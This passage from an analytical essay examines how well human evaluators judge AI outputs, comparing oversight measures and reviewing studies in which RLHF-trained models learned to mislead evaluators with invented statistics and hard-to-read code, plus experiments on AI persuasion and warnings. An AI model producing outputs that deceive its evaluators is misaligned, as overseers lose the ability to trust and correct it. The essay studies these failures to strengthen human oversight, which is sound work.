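The gains from evidence and the bonus are the differences that Jain and colleagues measured. Another option in the table is to have five people judge each sentence and take the majority verdict. In a follow-up where all raters saw the evidence, a majority vote among about five raters increased accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%.

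| Change | Extra time | Extra cost | Extra correct judgements | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show evidence | 100 minutes | $20 | 6.0 | 17 minutes, $3.33 |
| Pay a bonus | 100 minutes | $31 | 1.6 | 63 minutes, $19 |
| Five votes instead of one | 1,600 minutes | $320 | 9.4 | 170 minutes, $34 |
| Review every tenth justification | 100 minutes, plus 50 for the reviewer | $45 | Not measured | Unknown |

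Evidence is the cheapest of the measured options, although the table leaves out the cost of building and running the AI. Its low cost also depends on it improving raters' accuracy. For the practised raters, whose gain from evidence was not significant, the cost of each extra correct judgement could be many times higher.

The bonus looks like worse value if the organisation has to pay for an answer key. If three fact-checkers, paid as much as the reviewer, each spent four minutes on every tenth sentence, the key would cost $60, raising the cost of each extra correct judgement to about $57. The gain of 1.6 points could also be due to chance, in which case the money would not improve accuracy.

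Nobody has measured how much a reviewer improves evaluators' accuracy on AI outputs. By the table's figures, the review would have to produce 13.5 more correct judgements per 100 to be as efficient as evidence, but only 1.3 more to be as efficient as five votes. A five-second accuracy prompt before every tenth sentence would take less than a minute per 100 sentences, so a tiny gain would justify it.

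The cost of each extra correct choice depends on the AI's error rate as well as the evaluator's wage. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was right, people took a median of 236 seconds with arguments for and against, compared with 204 seconds with a single suggestion. If this 32-second delay is the same when the AI is wrong, each extra correct choice takes 4.6 minutes of additional evaluator time with an AI that is wrong half the time, and 29 minutes with one that is wrong 20% of the time.

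### Fewer judgements and longer days

An evaluator who takes five minutes per sentence instead of four judges 12 an hour instead of 15. Based on the accuracy figures for evidence, she makes 8.8 correct judgements an hour instead of 10.1, and 3.2 wrong ones instead of 4.9. This may be a good trade if a wrong label does a lot of damage in training, but it is a bad one if the outputs she doesn't reach go to users unchecked.

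AI assistance doesn't necessarily save time. All nine kinds of assistance slowed the Gemini raters down by giving them more to read. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people who judged tutors' responses with AI help also took longer, and in most conditions they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

Sending people only the outputs the AI is uncertain about saves far more time. At the raters' early pace of about 25 sentences an hour, one judgement on each of the 1,918 sentences would take about 76 hours. The 280 uncertain ones would take about 20 hours, even at the slower pace of 14 an hour. An organisation could use some of the saved hours for second opinions or reviews. But the AI was also wrong about roughly 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, and nobody would see those errors unless people also checked a random sample.

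The experiments are a poor guide to fatigue because they cover little work per person. Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions, Sekwenz and colleagues showed 12 posts, and Jain and colleagues analysed at most the first 42 ratings from each person. An evaluator with a quota of 100 sentences a day would need 6 hours 40 minutes at four minutes each. An extra minute of checking per sentence would raise that to 8 hours 20 minutes. If her employer doesn't lower the quota, she will probably hurry through the last sentences, which may cancel the benefit of the extra checking earlier in the day.

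Repetition could also be a problem, because a warning that appears above every sentence may, like accuracy prompts, become less effective as people get used to it. An employer could measure both problems by planting known errors throughout the day and comparing each evaluator's d′ in the first and last hours. If d′ falls, shorter shifts might help more than another reminder.

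## When outputs are optimised to persuade

In most of the experiments described so far, the wrong outputs were ordinary mistakes that nobody had selected for how readily people accept them. Developers select outputs in roughly this way when they train a model on evaluators' approval, keep the best-rated of several answers or release whichever version of a model users prefer. This optimises outputs to persuade, even if nobody meant them to mislead, and a defence that works on ordinary mistakes may not work on them.

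### How selection hides errors

Evaluators reject some wrong outputs because they can see the flaw, such as a contradiction or an impossible date, but accept others because the text shows no sign of the error. If developers favour the outputs that evaluators accept, visible flaws become rarer and hidden flaws make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong outputs, 70 have visible flaws and 30 have hidden flaws that evaluators never catch by reading. Selection then changes the mix to 10 with visible flaws and 90 with hidden flaws. The table shows how many of the 100 wrong outputs evaluators accept.

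| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators notice 50% of visible flaws | 65 | 95 |
| Evaluators notice 80% of visible flaws | 44 | 92 |
| 50% of visible flaws, and verification catches 40% of hidden ones | 53 | 59 |
| 80% of visible flaws, and verification catches 40% of hidden ones | 32 | 56 |

Raising the detection of visible flaws from 50% to 80% would be an exceptionally good result for a reminder or a bonus. This improvement cuts accepted errors from 65 to 44 before selection, but only from 95 to 92 afterwards, because few visible flaws remain. Independent verification becomes more valuable after selection, preventing 36 accepted errors instead of 12.

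The mix can change quickly, and the better a defence works on visible flaws, the sooner few of them remain. If evaluators notice half of the visible flaws, and each new batch of wrong outputs has the same mix as the ones they last accepted, the share with visible flaws falls from 70% to 54%, then to 37%, 23% and 13%. If evaluators notice 80%, the share falls to 32% and then to 9%.

The example leaves out correct outputs, which evaluators also accept. Selection therefore favours being right as well as looking right, and a model trained on approval may make fewer mistakes overall. If the model produced 40 wrong outputs instead of 100, with the new mix, evaluators who notice half of the visible flaws would accept 38 errors instead of 65, even though they would catch a smaller share. Whether selection does more harm than good depends on whether training more easily makes outputs right or makes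 them look right.

### Three to ten minutes with a trained model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge outputs from models before and after RLHF. In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

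A correct judgement earned evaluators $3 instead of $1.50 in the question-answering task, and up to $9 in the programming task.

Training the models made evaluators approve more of their outputs but barely made the outputs more accurate. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One predicted how people judge such arguments, and the other predicted which answers chatbot users prefer in general. The figures for wrong outputs cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

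| | Wrong outputs accepted | All judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Lower effort doesn't explain the change. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model's training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

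Nor had evaluators simply become readier to accept everything. If the share of right outputs stays the same, as it nearly did, then

change in right outputs accepted = (change in approval − change in mistaken judgements) / 2

with everything measured per 100 outputs. Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, in the order of the table. The number of right outputs accepted therefore fell by about 5 in the first comparison, rose by about 1 in the second and did not change in the third. Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs, so the evaluators' discrimination had become worse.

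Training changed the models' errors much as the selection argument predicts. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model made fewer of the common slips that students looked for first, and its code was harder to read. Some of its wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

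When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from what the training rewarded.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the question-answering task, the reward model scored each argument without access to the passage, so it could not tell which answer was right. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, and they estimated that more than 86% of these excerpts lacked the information needed to answer the question. Under these conditions, the model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

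The critics found milder faults in the programming task. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three comparisons, question answering with the general reward. They switched to a newer model that could read the full passage, gave that passage to both the reward model and the model in training, and had the newer model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy to about 70%, whereas the original model had ended at about 50%, no better than guessing.

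The critics also cut the text again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference. The critics did not test those two changes separately.

They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. They also consider the risk plausible for future models. But they doubt that the experiment shows how much this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers rely on annotators.

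In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team said that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators seldom have time to check a long source and that many developers cut texts short to save computing power. The team had not instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded deception directly. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned the missing passages.

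The corrected experiment shows that a properly informed model becomes more accurate, but it had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people find the remaining errors easier or harder to spot. The critique also doesn't overturn the original finding that paid evaluators accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. How often ordinary training produces such outputs remains unsettled. The original experiment is most informative about situations where the people or programs giving feedback can't check the answer, which is also where a defence would be most useful.

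*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate support. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also made misleading language more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 10%. However, an increase in misleading language does not show that evaluators accepted more errors.

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

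*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate persuasion on questions with right answers. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid to succeed or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful, but they were not allowed to search the web.

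| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| No persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude drew people towards whichever answer it argued for. If we count choosing the other answer as a rejection, as we did for the Gemini raters, d′ is about 1.06 whether people talked with Claude or answered alone. (The paper's separate figures on compliance with Claude imply a d′ of about 1.3.) On this measure, the conversation did little or nothing to help quiz takers tell good advice from bad.

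All the quiz takers were paid for accuracy, so the experiment shows that pay was not enough to protect them. It can't show how much the pay helped, because it had no unpaid group for comparison.

Quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice as the quiz went on. Their compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the last. Compliance with its right advice didn't fall significantly, so people seem to have become slightly more selective as well as more suspicious. Compliance fell most after people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Evaluators may also become more careful after catching a model's error, but they need to know enough to catch it.

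A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a similar result. People were 75.3% accurate on their own and 57.8% accurate when the model argued for the wrong answer. Stronger models may also be harder to resist. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and others in which judges heard a model argue for an assigned answer that was right half the time. With stronger models, judges agreed more often and were less accurate.

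### More facts, less accuracy

Models can persuade people by overwhelming them with claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on political issues. Models changed opinions most when they concentrated on facts and evidence. Across different styles of argument, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale.

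One version of GPT-4o was less accurate when it concentrated on facts. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate, when it used other styles of argument. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

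The number of claims also makes checking harder. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. At the Gemini raters' early pace of 2.4 minutes per sentence, checking every claim would take 53 minutes instead of 13.

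Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in political opinions, which often have no right answer, so their results don't show that people became worse at judging facts. But an evaluator with three minutes could check only one or two of those 22 claims and would have to trust the rest.

### Reminders and warnings

The published trials of short messages against persuasive AI text have used warnings instead of reminders about accuracy. Unlike a reminder, a warning tells people something about the source.

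In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which a chatbot tried to change the political views of 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale, but did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take, in addition to the warning, made no detectable difference.

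A notice may have no effect if people already know what it says. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. Without a notice, the chatbot shifted views by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated did not reduce the shift, which was 13.1 points, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A notice that also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, cut the shift to 6.3 points.

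Timing may matter too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested four kinds of warning about manipulative chatbots. Only one, a simple warning that appeared during the conversation, significantly reduced how often people followed the AI's recommendation, from 71.7% to 53.7%. That warning didn't make them significantly more likely to flag the manipulation.

These trials show that warnings can weaken persuasion, but not that they help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. The two political experiments measured opinions, and the chatbot was always trying to change them. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

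The quiz results give a rough idea of when a warning could lower accuracy. If a warning halved Claude's influence, whichever answer it argued for, quiz takers' accuracy would rise from 55.1% to about 62.7% when Claude argued for the wrong answer, but fall from 82.4% to 76.3% when it argued for the right one. The warning would then improve overall accuracy only if Claude argued for the wrong answer more than about 45% of the time. If Claude did so 20% of the time, the warning would lower overall accuracy by about 3 points. An organisation might still want the warning if accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a good output.

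A plain accuracy prompt probably has a smaller effect, whether helpful or harmful. It gives an evaluator no information about the source, and she already knows that her job is to judge accuracy. This suggests that it should help when she has stopped paying attention and the output has visible flaws, but do almost nothing about hidden ones. A prompt to look up the claim on which the answer depends could help more, but that is an instruction to verify, not just a reminder that accuracy matters.

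### What pay can still buy

Nobody seems to have published a trial that varies how much evaluators are paid for accuracy when they judge AI text written to persuade. The RLHF and quiz experiments show only that people who are paid to be right still accept many persuasive errors.

The closest evidence comes from the film questions described earlier, where the AI's advice was wrong but not designed to persuade. People with the AI gave more wrong answers and rarely admitted ignorance. In the experiment with 843 people, Marcoccia and colleagues found that, without stakes, people declined to answer 32% of questions on their own but only 2% with the AI available. When they were paid for accuracy and charged for mistakes, the figures were 41% and 8%, so the stakes restored only a little of their doubt. Because a fluent answer can make evaluators feel sure, letting them answer "unsure" may protect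 them less than one would hope.

The cost-benefit formula from the section on pay suggests why. Suppose a correct judgement earns $1 and one output in five is wrong. A careful reading that catches 80% of visible flaws is worth about 11 cents with the original mix of flaws, but only 1.6 cents after selection. An employer would have to pay about seven times as much per correct judgement to make that reading worthwhile, and evaluators would still miss the hidden flaws.

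Pay should help more when evaluators can verify claims independently but don't bother to. After selection, a search that catches 40% of hidden flaws is worth about 7 cents. If the search takes 2.4 minutes and the evaluator values her time at $12 an hour, the search costs her 48 cents, and she would need almost $7 per correct judgement to break even. If the output had also fooled the experts who wrote the answer key, a bonus would do harm.

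### Justifying a persuasive answer

No trial seems to have tested accountability against persuasive AI text either, so its effects can only be inferred. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that accountability erodes when outputs are optimised to persuade. They discuss police forces that use general-purpose AI, and worry that fluent rationalisations only look like explanations. The danger is that a person can be formally responsible for a decision when the AI has done most of the analysis behind it.

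In one case from the RLHF experiment, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics. An evaluator agreed with it, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." A reviewer who had not checked the statistics would probably accept this reason. When an output includes a justification, an evaluator can satisfy a reviewer by repeating it.

Holding an evaluator accountable to a reviewer should help only if the reviewer asks for evidence from outside the output, such as a passage in the original source. It will probably do nothing if the evaluator can take her reasons from the output itself. It could even hurt if expecting questions makes her give weight to many accurate but irrelevant claims, as in the dilution effect. The reviewer may be persuaded by the same output, so it might be better if the reviewer saw the evaluator's evidence before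 reading the model's argument.

In *AI Watchdog*, requiring a written response to the warning had no detectable advantage over the warning alone. But participants didn't expect to defend their response to a reviewer, so a real review might work better.

### Time away from the text

The evaluators in the RLHF experiment had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or perhaps 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read that much. The evaluators therefore had to depend heavily on the model's argument, and a quotation out of context would have been much harder to spot than if they had read the whole passage. Twenty or thirty minutes would probably have made many hidden flaws visible, but this is a guess, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit.

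Extra time might have helped the programming students less, because they could already run the programs, and some faulty programs passed every test they wrote. Another ten minutes of similar tests could have made them more confident in a faulty program. They would have needed different tests to find the fault, such as ones with larger or more unusual inputs.

More time in conversation with a persuasive model could do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. However, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions talked to it for longer than people who saw no notice, but changed their views less. What people know about the chatbot seems to affect how they use their time with it.

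People seldom use a conversation to check facts unprompted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Of the 1,927 messages its users sent to a manipulative AI, only 21 (1.1%) asked for sources or proof. Users were much more likely to question the AI's logic or raise considerations it had ignored. Even asking for sources isn't independent verification if the AI chooses which sources to show.

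Giving people time before they see the AI's text may also help. In an experiment on critical thinking, Zhi and colleagues found that having enough time did little for people who could use a language model from the start. The model wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and the experiment measured people's own arguments, so the result may not carry over to evaluators. But it fits the earlier evidence that people judge better when they form their own view first.

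Extra time should therefore help evaluators who spend it on independent sources, but not when no source they can reach would expose the error. Spending it on the output itself is probably more dangerous when the output is optimised to persuade than when it contains ordinary mistakes, because persuasive text is more convincing at first and gains more from each rereading. Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even though nobody had trained the model specifically to convince them.

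Selection can eventually weaken independent verification too. If developers train a model on verdicts that evaluators reached by checking sources, the training rewards accuracy more strongly, but the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that those checks miss. An organisation could limit this by having some evaluators make separate checks and never using the results to train models or choose between them. Those separate checks would continue to show how many errors the ordinary evaluators miss.
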